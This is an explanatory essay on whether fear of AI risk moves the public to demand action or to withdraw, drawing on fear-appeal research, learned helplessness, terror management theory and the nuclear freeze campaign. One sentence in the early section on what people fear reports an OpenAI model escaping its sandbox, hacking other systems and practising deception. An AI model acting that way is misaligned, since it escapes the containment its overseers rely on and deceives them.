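# Fear of AI risk: does it lead the public to demand action or to give up?

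## What counts as activation, and what counts as resignation?

In polls in many countries, most people say that artificial intelligence (AI) worries them, but few of those who are worried have marched, joined a group or written to a legislator about it. Psychologists, political scientists and campaigners explain this in different ways. They disagree most about whether frightening people about AI makes them more likely to make demands of governments and companies or more likely to give up.

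Activation means going from worrying to demanding something of an institution. People show it by voting on the issue, signing a petition, contacting an official, joining or donating to a group, or protesting. Resignation is withdrawal by people who see the threat but think nothing they or their institutions do will change it.

Many people who worry about AI are neither activated nor resigned. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013), in *The social psychology of protest*, distinguish action to improve one's own position from action to improve a group's position, and much of the response to AI is individual. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) describes a June survey of 2,055 UK adults in which 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely over privacy and security. These people are acting on their worry without demanding that anyone else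 act. People who fear for their jobs often respond individually too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found in focus groups that people cared deeply about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### What people fear

A proximate harm is one that is happening now or is close to daily life, such as a lost job, a child's attachment to a chatbot, or a higher power bill because of data centres. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

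Some fears fall between current problems and future catastrophes. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran "dial tests", focus groups in which people register their reactions to a message moment by moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) lists current problems (jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy), future catastrophes, and some "emerging" problems between the two. Its example of an emerging problem is an OpenAI model that got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and practised deception. This has already happened, but much of its importance lies in what a stronger model might do. How near a danger feels also depends on the person. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people take in a danger more readily when they can tie it to their own experience.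 A parent whose teenager confides in a chatbot can do that, but almost nobody can do it with a machine takeover.

### From awareness to costly action

Between hearing of a danger and doing something about it lie several steps, which researchers measure separately:

1. Awareness: the person has heard that AI may cause some harm.
2. Concern: the person tells a pollster that the harm is worrying.
3. Policy support: the person agrees in a survey that a rule or a slowdown would be good, which costs nothing.
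4. Salience: the issue ranks high among the problems the person considers important.
5. Stated intention: the person says "I would sign" or "I would go".
6. Costly action: the person gives up time, money or a vote that might have gone elsewhere, or puts a name to a public demand.

People do not always take the steps in this order. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals come to join movements, includes a study of 34 women, only 8 of whom had become involved on their own initiative. Many of the women attributed their involvement to a change in their beliefs, but for most of them that change came after they had met people already in the movement.

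Far fewer people can act on an opinion than hold it. In a Dutch study from the 1980s, 74% of the sample opposed the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, but only 4% took part in a large demonstration against it. To take part, an opponent needed contact with the peace movement, acquaintances who were going, no illness or work in the way, and a belief that marching would have some effect. People expected the march to push the Dutch government to work against the arms race, but not to stop the missiles. Klandermans, who ran the study with Dirk Oegema, calls winning people's agreement "consensus mobilization" and getting them to take part "action mobilization".

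Some people who intend to act never do, too. Oegema and Klandermans also followed a petition against the missiles. Of the people who had said they would sign, 18.2% changed their minds within several months, and 14.8% of the remainder never signed. So only about 70 of every 100 people who said they would sign did, even though signing takes a minute. The dropouts tended to be weakly committed and to have few people around them who backed the petition or had signed it.

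A message that works at one step may also do little at another. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, using chatbots to discuss real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They measured support for each petition and whether people went to a separate website and signed it. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The chatbots' effects on opinion and on signing were only weakly correlated, at 0.05 across fifteen versions and 0.18 across eight. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support but the worst of eight ways to raise signing. In exploratory analyses, opinion moved mainly among people who had not backed the cause,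 while signing rose mainly among people who already had.

Those correlations need some caution. With eight data points, only a very strong relationship would have reached statistical significance, and the eight approaches differed little in the signatures they won (16.2 to 23.7 points), which left little variation to correlate. The participants were also paid volunteers. Even so, these results make it hard to keep treating a change in opinion as a proxy for a change in behavior.

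The harms that most make people see AI as a threat may also differ from those that most make them act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a news report on a London protest, mentions research by Social Change Lab, a UK organisation that studies social movements, in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. When Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most make them act, those about jobs and children ranked highest. The contrast is only suggestive, because the weapons messages in that test were about weapons of mass destruction rather than autonomous weapons.

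Trippenbach and colleagues argue that salience also matters because elites and institutions largely set policy on issues the public ranks low, no matter how many people would approve of a stricter policy. AI still ranked low in their 2025 survey of five countries.

### Resignation and its look-alikes

Inaction is poor evidence of resignation. In March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led more than 150,000 people to leave their homes temporarily. Residents then formed a group to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up, but only 13% of those who agreed with its aims took part in its activities. The sociologists Edward Walsh and Rex Warland asked the rest why they had not, and *Micromobilization* reports their answers. The largest share, 26%, did not know that the group existed. Another 18% had family and personal preoccupations, 8% said nobody had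 invited them, and 5% cited political powerlessness. People may not like telling an interviewer that they have given up, and some of the preoccupied 18% perhaps had. The comparison with AI is also loose, because these residents had one plant nearby and one plain demand.

Several attitudes toward AI risk can be mistaken for resignation, including indifference and disbelief. Indifferent people have heard the warnings but do not much care. Disbelievers might care, but they think the harm will not come. Neither group has given up hope of stopping the threat, because neither sees one.

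Avoidance is harder to spot. Someone may switch off a programme about human extinction because they believe it. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from reminders of death by minimising or rejecting them. A person who does this may have no view on whether action would work, and might sign a petition the next day if a friend offered one.

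People can also soberly judge that their own effort would be wasted, since one letter among fifty thousand will not change a vote. And because a law would protect everyone, including those who stayed at home, a self-interested person may leave the work to others (the "free-rider problem") while fully expecting the law to pass. Resigned people believe that neither they nor institutions can make a difference. That belief can be reasonable too. Somebody who has studied the competition between AI companies, concluded that no government can slow it and stopped trying is resigned by this definition, and could be right.

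People can also give up on one remedy and keep working on others. During the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal knew that a number of experts had called for a pause in development, but he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) connects the remark with a belief that AI is inevitable, which industry witnesses at the hearings often expressed. Yet Blumenthal was also chairing hearings on how to regulate the technology, so he had not withdrawn from the issue.

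Distrust of politicians is not a reliable sign either. According to van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, the most and least active people are both cynical about politics, but the most active feel unfairly treated, while the least active feel fairly treated.

### Fear, dread, anger, hope and helplessness

Psychologists distinguish emotions partly by how a person interprets her situation. Suppose a bookkeeper learns that her employer is trying out AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. She feels fear if she cannot tell what will happen and thinks that circumstances, more than any person, will decide it. Lerner and Keltner (2000) describe fear this way in *Beyond valence*, and also class it as unpleasant. Dread is a heavier feeling about a hazard she cannot control at all, such as the disappearance of her whole occupation. Researchers on risk perception call such a hazard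 a "dread risk".

The bookkeeper is angry if she is sure what happened and blames someone who could have done otherwise, such as the finance director, who wanted a smaller payroll. Angry people hold an identifiable person, company or government responsible, while fearful people often do not. She feels hope if the outcome is uncertain and a good one looks possible, perhaps because her union is bargaining over the trial. She feels helpless if she expects the loss and sees nothing she or anyone else could do to prevent it.

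People can feel helpless without being resigned. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) includes a post by a user who describes failing to reach a person through automated customer service and fears a future in which all essential services work that way. Another user calls AI development a high-stakes gamble and urges slower deployment, regulation and public resistance. The first user makes no demand but hasn't clearly given up either, since they are complaining in public.

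### Three kinds of efficacy

The hopeful bookkeeper and the helpless one differ mainly in what they believe action can achieve. Psychologists call such beliefs efficacy and distinguish several kinds. Imagine a bill that would require companies to test powerful AI models before release.

Self-efficacy is the belief that one can take the recommended action. For example, a voter may believe she can find out who represents her and write a sensible letter about the bill. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action or policy would reduce the threat, in this case that the bill's tests would catch a dangerous model in time. Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can change the outcome, for example that ten thousand such letters would get the bill passed. A person can easily hold one of these beliefs without another. A software engineer might find the letter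 very easy to write but think the tests are worthless.

Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans cite work in which confidence in the group predicts who joins a protest better than confidence in oneself does. They add that people must also think the political system will respond. But people with little faith in their influence are more likely than others to turn to illegal protest, and some people value a goal so highly that they act regardless of their chance of success.

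### Polls and experiments

A poll can show that people who fear AI also want to regulate it, but not that the fear makes them want regulation, since both might come from an older distrust of technology companies. In a randomised survey experiment, researchers assign respondents to groups at random, give each group a different message and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

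*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. Inducing fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans for precautions, while inducing anger lowered both. A poll that counted everyone upset about terrorism as "concerned" would have combined the two groups. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on AI, with 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy. Such experiments are limited because respondents usually see a message once and answer questions minutes later, often about what they intend to do.

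### Two claims about fear, and the "mobilization gap"

One side holds that fear motivates the public to demand action, because few people lobby for protection from something that does not frighten them. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans argue that every protest centers on a grievance, and they list unexpected threats as one kind. Trippenbach and colleagues, who advise against leading with extinction, concede that early warnings of mortal danger are what moved people already working on AI safety. On this view, campaigners who play down the danger give up what is most likely to get busy people to act.

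The other side holds that fear without a way out produces despair. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the stories that move people to act have someone to rescue and a part for the listener to play. Extinction offers neither, so the listener feels powerless. On this view, more alarm makes people withdraw further unless the message also gives them something worth doing.

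The motive view and the despair view could both be partly true, since fear might be necessary for people to demand action but not enough on its own. If a message only makes people more afraid of AI, demands should rise on the motive view and fall on the despair view. Terror management theory fits neither prediction well. People who push away the thought of death are avoiding it, which is not evidence that they despair.

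Both sides are trying to explain what Nadel (2025) calls the "mobilization gap", the AI safety movement's inability to turn passive concern into active participation. Nadel, the director of Social Change Lab, uses the term in a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, and points to the absence of mass demonstrations, the lack of grassroots pressure on policymakers and the limited participation in advocacy groups. An earlier article from the same organisation, published by Waging Nonviolence (2025), contrasted scattered local campaigns over AI with the climate movement's global call for action.

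The phrase is a useful description, but it can suggest that concern normally turns into participation and that AI is the exception. The 4% who marched in the Netherlands and the 13% who took part near Three Mile Island suggest that low participation is normal. Organisers may also be responsible for some of the gap between concern and participation. Most AI safety advocacy had been "insider-focused" and cut off from wider public energy, according to a Social Change Lab report quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues more generally that attitudes alone rarely produce collective action, which also depends on shared identities and goals that somebody has to supply. By the time of the 2026 march from OpenAI's London offices, the movement had begun to reach people outside insider circles. Transformer's reporter expected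 everyone there to be talking about that week's dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the marchers asked about it had not been following it.

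## Why can the same fear lead to action or to withdrawal?

Health researchers were debating whether fear motivates or paralyses people decades before anyone asked this about AI. They tested it with "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger to get people to take a precaution. They showed volunteers fear appeals about tooth decay, smoking or HIV and recorded what the volunteers then believed, planned and did. Some followed the advice, while others dismissed the message or put it out of their minds.

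The communication researcher Kim Witte offered the best-known explanation of this split. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), she tried to explain why fear appeals fail as well as why they succeed, and she made the emotion of fear central again.

### The extended parallel process model

Witte's theory is called the extended parallel process model. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) illustrates it with skin cancer. A sunbather who reads a warning first judges the threat, meaning how bad the disease is and how likely she is to get it. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant to her, she stops there and does nothing. If it seems serious and likely, she becomes afraid, and the fear makes her consider what she could do. She then judges efficacy, which is whether sunscreen prevents skin cancer (response efficacy) and whether she would manage to use it (self-efficacy).

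If she thinks she can protect herself, she tries to control the danger and packs sunscreen next time. If she thinks she can't, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, tell herself the warning is exaggerated, or resent the people behind it for trying to manipulate her. The greater the threat she perceives, the more strongly she reacts, but her sense of efficacy determines whether she tries to reduce her risk of cancer or only her fear of it.

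Witte's most distinctive prediction is that when a message gets scarier but efficacy stays the same, people's responses depend on how sure they are that they can cope. People who are sure they can cope become steadily more willing to act. People who are sure they can't cope turn to fear control at once. Those in between act more and more up to a "critical point", where the threat begins to outweigh their confidence, and then they turn to fear control too. If she is right, a campaigner who has won people over by alarming them could lose their support by making the message scarier.

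Witte doesn't recommend calming people down in general, though. In 1988 US health authorities said that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded because, according to Witte, they did not feel threatened. Those who thought radon was likely to be a serious problem in their own homes were more inclined to test.

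By her account, European authorities made the opposite mistake after the Chernobyl accident. They reassured people that reactors at home were safe, when people wanted to know what could be done. In a poll near two French nuclear stations, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened.

### Three readers of one warning

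Witte also turned the comparison of threat and efficacy into a score. She adds up a person's answers to questions about efficacy and subtracts the answers to questions about threat. A positive result predicts danger control and a negative one predicts fear control.

Imagine a newspaper article which warns that AI systems could escape human control within ten years. It asks readers to write to their representative in support of the testing bill from the earlier example. Three readers answer eight questions on a scale from 1 to 7, two for each belief:

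| Reader | Susceptibility | Severity | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Efficacy minus threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher | 5, 5 | 7, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 6 | 25 − 23 = +2 |
| Software engineer | 5, 5 | 7, 6 | 1, 2 | 6, 6 | 15 − 23 = −8 |
| Shopkeeper | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 15 − 8 = +7 |

The teacher and the engineer see the same threat. The teacher writes the letter because she thinks the tests would work. The engineer could easily write it too, but he thinks the tests are worthless, so he stops reading such articles or decides they are hype. The shopkeeper has the highest score of the three but does nothing, because the danger never seemed real enough for her to think about remedies. The score is therefore useful only for understanding people who already feel threatened.

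Adding the two kinds of efficacy together is also questionable. If the engineer gave the letter the top rating for ease, his score would rise from −8 to −6, even though a letter supporting a useless law is useless however easy it is to write.

The zero point depends on who is surveyed. Before subtracting, Witte converts the answers into standard scores, which express how far each person is from the sample average, so the average person in any sample scores zero. (The whole numbers above skip this step, as her own worked examples do.) Even if a whole country despaired, the score would still put a good part of the population in danger control. It can therefore rank people within a group, but it can't show whether the public as a whole has passed the critical point.

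Witte tested the score on 40 students who had read a message about AIDS. Twenty had positive scores and 19 had negative ones. The students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms, but the two groups' intentions to use them did not differ reliably. She presented this as a pilot study, and it is weak evidence.

Applying the model to politics instead of health creates a different problem. Witte counts "angry protests" by people who live near a nuclear reactor as fear control, alongside denial and avoidance. That makes sense for a health official who wants the public to follow advice, since protesters are rejecting the message. But a protest that demands something of a company or government is activation, and anger at whoever is responsible may drive it. A researcher who applied the model to AI without changing this classification would count some of the most active citizens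 as having failed to cope.

### Protection motivation theory

Witte built partly on protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983. It includes the same four beliefs (severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy) but adds two further factors. People weigh the threat against what they gain by carrying on as before, and they weigh their ability to cope against the drawbacks of acting. Together, these judgments determine how motivated they are to protect themselves.

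Both additions matter for AI. A student who uses a chatbot to write her essays has a reason not to dwell on where the technology is going. The retired teacher might believe everything in the article and still not write, because she looks after her grandchildren in the afternoons or doesn't want her friends to think she's a crank. Neither woman is in despair or denial. In Rogers's account the engineer's silence could also be a simple calculation, whereas in Witte's it is a way of managing fear. An observer could tell which by checking whether he avoids the subject or talks about it freely.

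It is hard to show that the beliefs in these theories cause people's responses to fear. *When information security depends on font size*, an experiment on computer-security warnings, compared a conspicuous, highly threatening warning with a less conspicuous, milder one. The stronger warning produced more fear and a stronger intention to take precautions. But the groups did not differ significantly in how vulnerable they felt, although that belief is supposed to help produce the intention. The researchers had to drop their measure of severity because answers to its questions were not consistent with one another. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) still lists the mechanisms behind fear appeals and the effect of defensive reactions among the field's unresolved issues.

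### Learned helplessness

Both theories start with somebody reading a message, but people may also learn to give up from experience. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported experiments in which they gave dogs electric shocks. Some dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but could not stop them. The researchers then put the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, but most of the others lay down and took the shocks. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions made no difference, and called the result "learned helplessness".

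Unlike dogs, people explain their failures to themselves, and Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale revised the theory in 1978 to account for this. They distinguished personal helplessness, in which a person thinks others could succeed where she can't, from universal helplessness, in which she thinks nobody could. Resignation about AI is close to universal helplessness, because a resigned person has given up on institutions as well as on herself.

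Maier and Seligman made a larger change in 2016. After decades of brain research, mostly in rats, they concluded in *Learned helplessness at fifty* that the original theory was backwards. Passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged bad events, but the animal can learn that it has control. When it detects control, a region at the front of the brain suppresses the passive response.

The revision changes what the theory would imply about the public. In the original account, people give up only after trying and failing, and very few have ever tried to influence AI policy. They might have generalised from other political defeats, but that is a further assumption. In the revised account, passivity is the default and needs no history of failure, and people become active after experiencing that they can make a difference. A local campaign that stopped a data centre could give people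 that experience. This is only an analogy, however, because the animals suffered shocks they could not escape, while most people have only read about AI catastrophe.

### What fear appeals do on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles on whether fear appeals work, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message and another saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. On average, the more frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour, taken together, by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended. This effect is modest but clearly positive, and it means that about 61% of the people who saw the more frightening message would end up above the comparison group's average.

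Messages with an efficacy statement, an assurance that people could take the recommended action or that it would work, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. The researchers found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

The meta-analysis of 248 studies also tested whether messages become less effective above some level of fear. High-fear messages worked about as well as moderate ones. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, the difference was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Only 71 of the 248 studies had people report how afraid they were, so this finding is more about the content of messages than about the emotion.

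*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) later examined which kind of reassurance helps. It combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants and counted only effects on intentions and behaviour, leaving out attitudes. The average effect was 0.31. It was 0.35 when the message explained that the recommended action works and 0.18 when it didn't. Telling people they were capable of the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). A campaigner would therefore do better to persuade the engineer that the tests would catch dangerous models than to send him a template for the letter.

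I would be wrong to conclude from this that self-efficacy is unimportant.

One reason for caution is that only one of the 84 manuscripts in the analysis varied information about self-efficacy and response efficacy separately. An earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, also points the other way. It examined whether people's beliefs had changed rather than what the message contained. Interventions that raised belief in both kinds of efficacy had an effect of 0.98, against 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy, although each figure rests on eight or fewer comparisons. The results may differ because telling people that something is easy rarely convinces them.

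There is less evidence about what people do after a frightening message than about what they intend to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

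### Does fear backfire when people feel powerless?

This does not yet settle whether Witte was right that fear leads confident people to act and hopeless people to withdraw. Her prediction is easily confused with a weaker one, in which threat and efficacy each add a fixed amount of action. Suppose that a sense of threat always adds two points and a sense of efficacy always adds three. Frightened and confident people then act most, with five points, but frightened and hopeless people still act more than hopeless people who are not afraid (two points against none). Under Witte's model, the frightened and hopeless people would act less, because fear makes hopeless people withdraw. Her model therefore predicts what statisticians call an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

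*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found the greatest change in behaviour when strong fear came with high efficacy, which fits both possibilities. It also found the most defensive responses when strong fear came with low efficacy, which fits Witte's model better. The strictest test, *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. It found a significant interaction, in which threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. But only six studies qualified, and finding that threat has no effect on people with low efficacy doesn't show that it makes them withdraw.

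Individual experiments in the tables of Tannenbaum and colleagues show how varied the results are:

- In Smalec and Klingle's study of people with bulimia, a stronger threat lowered help-seeking when efficacy was low (−0.60) and raised it when efficacy was high (1.40). This is the reversal that Witte predicts, but each comparison had only 22 people.
- Wong and Cappella's anti-smoking messages, with more than 270 people in each comparison, had no effect at low efficacy (−0.01) and a large one at high efficacy (0.81).
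- In a 1966 experiment by Chu with about 700 participants, threat changed behaviour even at low efficacy (0.36), and did so far more at high efficacy (1.71).

The two larger studies suggest that efficacy multiplies the effect of fear without showing that fear backfires when efficacy is missing.

Experts still disagree about what this research shows. *Appeals* (2022), an entry in an encyclopedia of health communication, concludes that fear appeals work only when perceived efficacy is high, while Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that they work with or without efficacy statements. Both could be right, because a message without an efficacy statement can still reach people who already feel capable. Most smokers, for example, already know that quitting would help. The average effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements is therefore weak evidence about people who believe that nothing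 works.

Few researchers have tried to convince people that they can't protect themselves, probably because doing so seems unethical. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the frightening message cast doubt on whether the recommended action works, and the average effect was still positive, at 0.23. In ten comparisons in which the message cast doubt on people's ability to act, the average effect was 0.09 and could have been zero. These results are evidence against a strong version of the view that fear leads to despair, but there were few comparisons, and the frightening messages may have been better written than the comparison messages.

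Studies that follow the same person through different levels of fear give some support for a critical point. Bigsby and Albarracín report a curved relation between fear and persuasion in these studies, but a straight line in comparisons between different people. A person could therefore pass the level of fear that persuades her most and begin to turn away while the group's average persuasion kept rising.

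### Terror management and the fear of extinction

Terror management theory gives another reason to expect withdrawal, specifically in response to messages about death. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, who proposed the theory in 1986, argued that people control their anxiety about dying by believing in a culture that will outlast them and by gaining self-esteem from living up to its standards. Immediately after a reminder of death, people push the thought away or argue with the evidence. Later, when they are no longer thinking about death, they defend their worldview and self-esteem more strongly.

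Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to the claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. They expect such a bold message to attract attention and then be dismissed, because it triggers the audience's defences. They suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to engage with it, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of doing so. They add that people underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic to them.

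As evidence, they point out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite well-publicised warnings, and that extinction came last among the themes in their message test. But people who found extinction implausible or remote would respond the same way, so neither result shows that people were avoiding the thought of death.

The theory itself is in doubt. Its classic experiments ask some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something else, then measure how strongly they defend their worldview. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. Participants who had written about death were no more inclined than the others to prefer the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. The effect did not appear even when laboratories followed advice from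 the original researchers. Defenders of the theory objected that many laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and that the effect reappeared in some analyses that excluded those laboratories. Sætrevik and Sjåstad also found no effect in two preregistered experiments published in 2022.

These failures concern the later defence of a worldview, so they leave open whether people push away a message about death while reading it, which matters more to the argument about AI. Studies of fear appeals test this more directly, since 89 of the 248 that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected used the word "death". The researchers tested three predictions from terror management theory and found support for none. On same-day measures, messages that mentioned death still moved people in the recommended direction, by 0.16.

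However, messages that did not mention death had a same-day effect of 0.34. The researchers treated the two figures as equal because their margins of error overlap, but figures can differ reliably even when their margins overlap. A direct comparison based on the published margins gives a difference of 0.18, plus or minus about 0.15, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Messages that mentioned death had a larger effect (0.35) when researchers measured the outcome more than two weeks later, as one would expect if people push the thought away at first. The messages differed in many other ways, and this is one comparison among many. It suggests that mentioning death may weaken a message somewhat, but not that most people are incapable of responding to a message that does so.

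Trippenbach and colleagues concede that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public although it was full of death. They argue that this was because many viewers could connect it with the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a link to personal experience can overcome people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, and the main obstacle to messages about AI extinction may be that the danger feels abstract.

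### From a private precaution to a public demand

About 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health, and health messages usually promote actions that a person can take alone. A tetanus vaccination protects a person whether or not the neighbours get one, but a letter supporting AI testing can reduce the danger only if many other people also act.

Response efficacy then depends on several steps all succeeding. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that enough other people will write, a 40% chance that legislators will then pass the bill, a 50% chance that companies will comply properly and a 50% chance that the tests will catch a dangerous model. The campaign then has a 5% chance of success, even though no single step looks hopeless. Her own letter changes that chance by much less than five percentage points. She may still write out of duty or solidarity,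 but neither Witte's model nor Rogers's includes these motives.

She may also be tempted to rely on other people's letters instead of writing her own, whereas sunscreen protects only the person who wears it. The meta-analyses classify messages by self-efficacy and response efficacy, so they can't show how much a belief in collective efficacy would add.

The most useful advice from the health research is Bigsby and Albarracín's recommendation that a fear appeal should always explain that the proposed action works. It is also the hardest advice for AI campaigners to follow. A doctor can say a tetanus vaccine works because long experience supports the claim. Nobody has comparable evidence that a testing law would prevent a loss of control over AI, so a campaigner who promised this would be overstating what is known.

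Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they asked for a single act (0.43) as when they asked for a repeated one (0.21). This result may apply better to AI risk. If so, a frightening message would probably work better when it asks readers for a signature than when it asks them to attend meetings every month, though a movement needs people to do both.

The few studies on environmental and social dangers come closest to the problem of AI. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 in 11 such comparisons, against 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 in 13 samples. They include a small 1965 experiment by Powell, in which a threat to the listener's family changed attitudes considerably (0.84), while a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01). The experiment is weak evidence because each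 comparison had fewer than 30 men, but it raises the possibility that a shared danger moves people less than one that threatens somebody they love.

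## What did fear of nuclear war and climate change lead people to do?

Nuclear war and climate change resemble AI risk more than tooth decay or skin cancer do, because no one can escape them through personal precautions. Both have frightened many people for decades and have produced mass movements.

### Psychic numbing

In 1962 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they could see clearly what was happening around them. Lifton called this "psychic closing-off", and he used "psychic numbing" for a duller state that could last for years. He later applied "psychic numbing" to ordinary citizens who had never been near a nuclear explosion. He argued that they know nuclear weapons could kill them but keep that knowledge apart from their feelings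 so that they can get on with their lives.

Lifton's idea of numbing is hard to test, because someone who seems calm about nuclear war may be numb, may be indifferent, or may think it unlikely. If numbing was as common as Lifton believed, it was not permanent. Within a few years of 1979, Americans who had lived with nuclear weapons for more than three decades were marching and voting against them in very large numbers.

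### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 peace groups in the United States were asking their government to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a researcher on defence and disarmament, thought this was a mistake. As the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts, Forsberg told a meeting of activists that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop together. She then wrote a short "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked both governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She emphasised in it that a freeze would keep the two sides level, so a voter who distrusted the Soviet Union could still support it.

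Organisers in Massachusetts collected enough signatures to put the freeze proposal on the ballot as an advisory question. One of them, interviewed in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, called the question a "marvelous tool for educating people", because it gave them a reason to hold house meetings and rallies and make television spots. Other places copied the method, and by the autumn of 1982 about 30% of American voters had a freeze question on their ballots, according to Macmillan's *Documents 28.2 and 28.3 The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) reports that more than 11 million people voted in favour, and that the freeze won in nine of ten states and in all but three of 37 local referendums. Arizona was the only state where it lost, and it got 76% in Wisconsin and 66% in New Jersey. About 750,000 people had also rallied for it in New York's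 Central Park that year.

The campaign gave frightened people three things that fear alone did not: a single demand that fitted into one sentence, knowledge of which governments had to meet it, and a way to act on it at their own polling station, alongside their neighbours. Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)* reproduces the Wisconsin question, which even specified how the demand would be delivered. Voters decided whether the state's secretary of state should inform the President and Congress that the people of Wisconsin wanted a mutual, verified moratorium and reduction.

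However, the votes are weaker evidence of activation than the total suggests. They weren't binding, and most voters were already at the polls to choose a governor or a senator, so voting for the freeze took little more effort than telling a pollster they liked it. Collecting signatures or travelling to Central Park took much more effort, and far fewer people did either.

It is also unclear how much the demand for a freeze added to the effect of the fear, because both were strong at the same time. Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982, the year of the votes, according to survey data reviewed in Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis. A freeze campaign in a calmer year might have failed. The campaign may also have caused some of the fear, since it spent a lot of its time telling people what a nuclear war would do.

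The campaign drew a good deal of attention from the government but did not win a freeze. In 1982 the White House set up a group of officials to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion, and the House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes. In May 1983 the House passed a resolution that supported a freeze but tied it to later arms cuts. A newspaper report, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, described the vote as symbolic.

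### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. More than 80 million Americans watched it. The film showed the harm at length but, unlike the freeze campaign, offered viewers nothing to do about it.

Two groups of researchers measured the effects of the film *The Day After* and came to different conclusions. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them, and they thought they were less likely to survive one and were less keen to do so. They also believed less strongly that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

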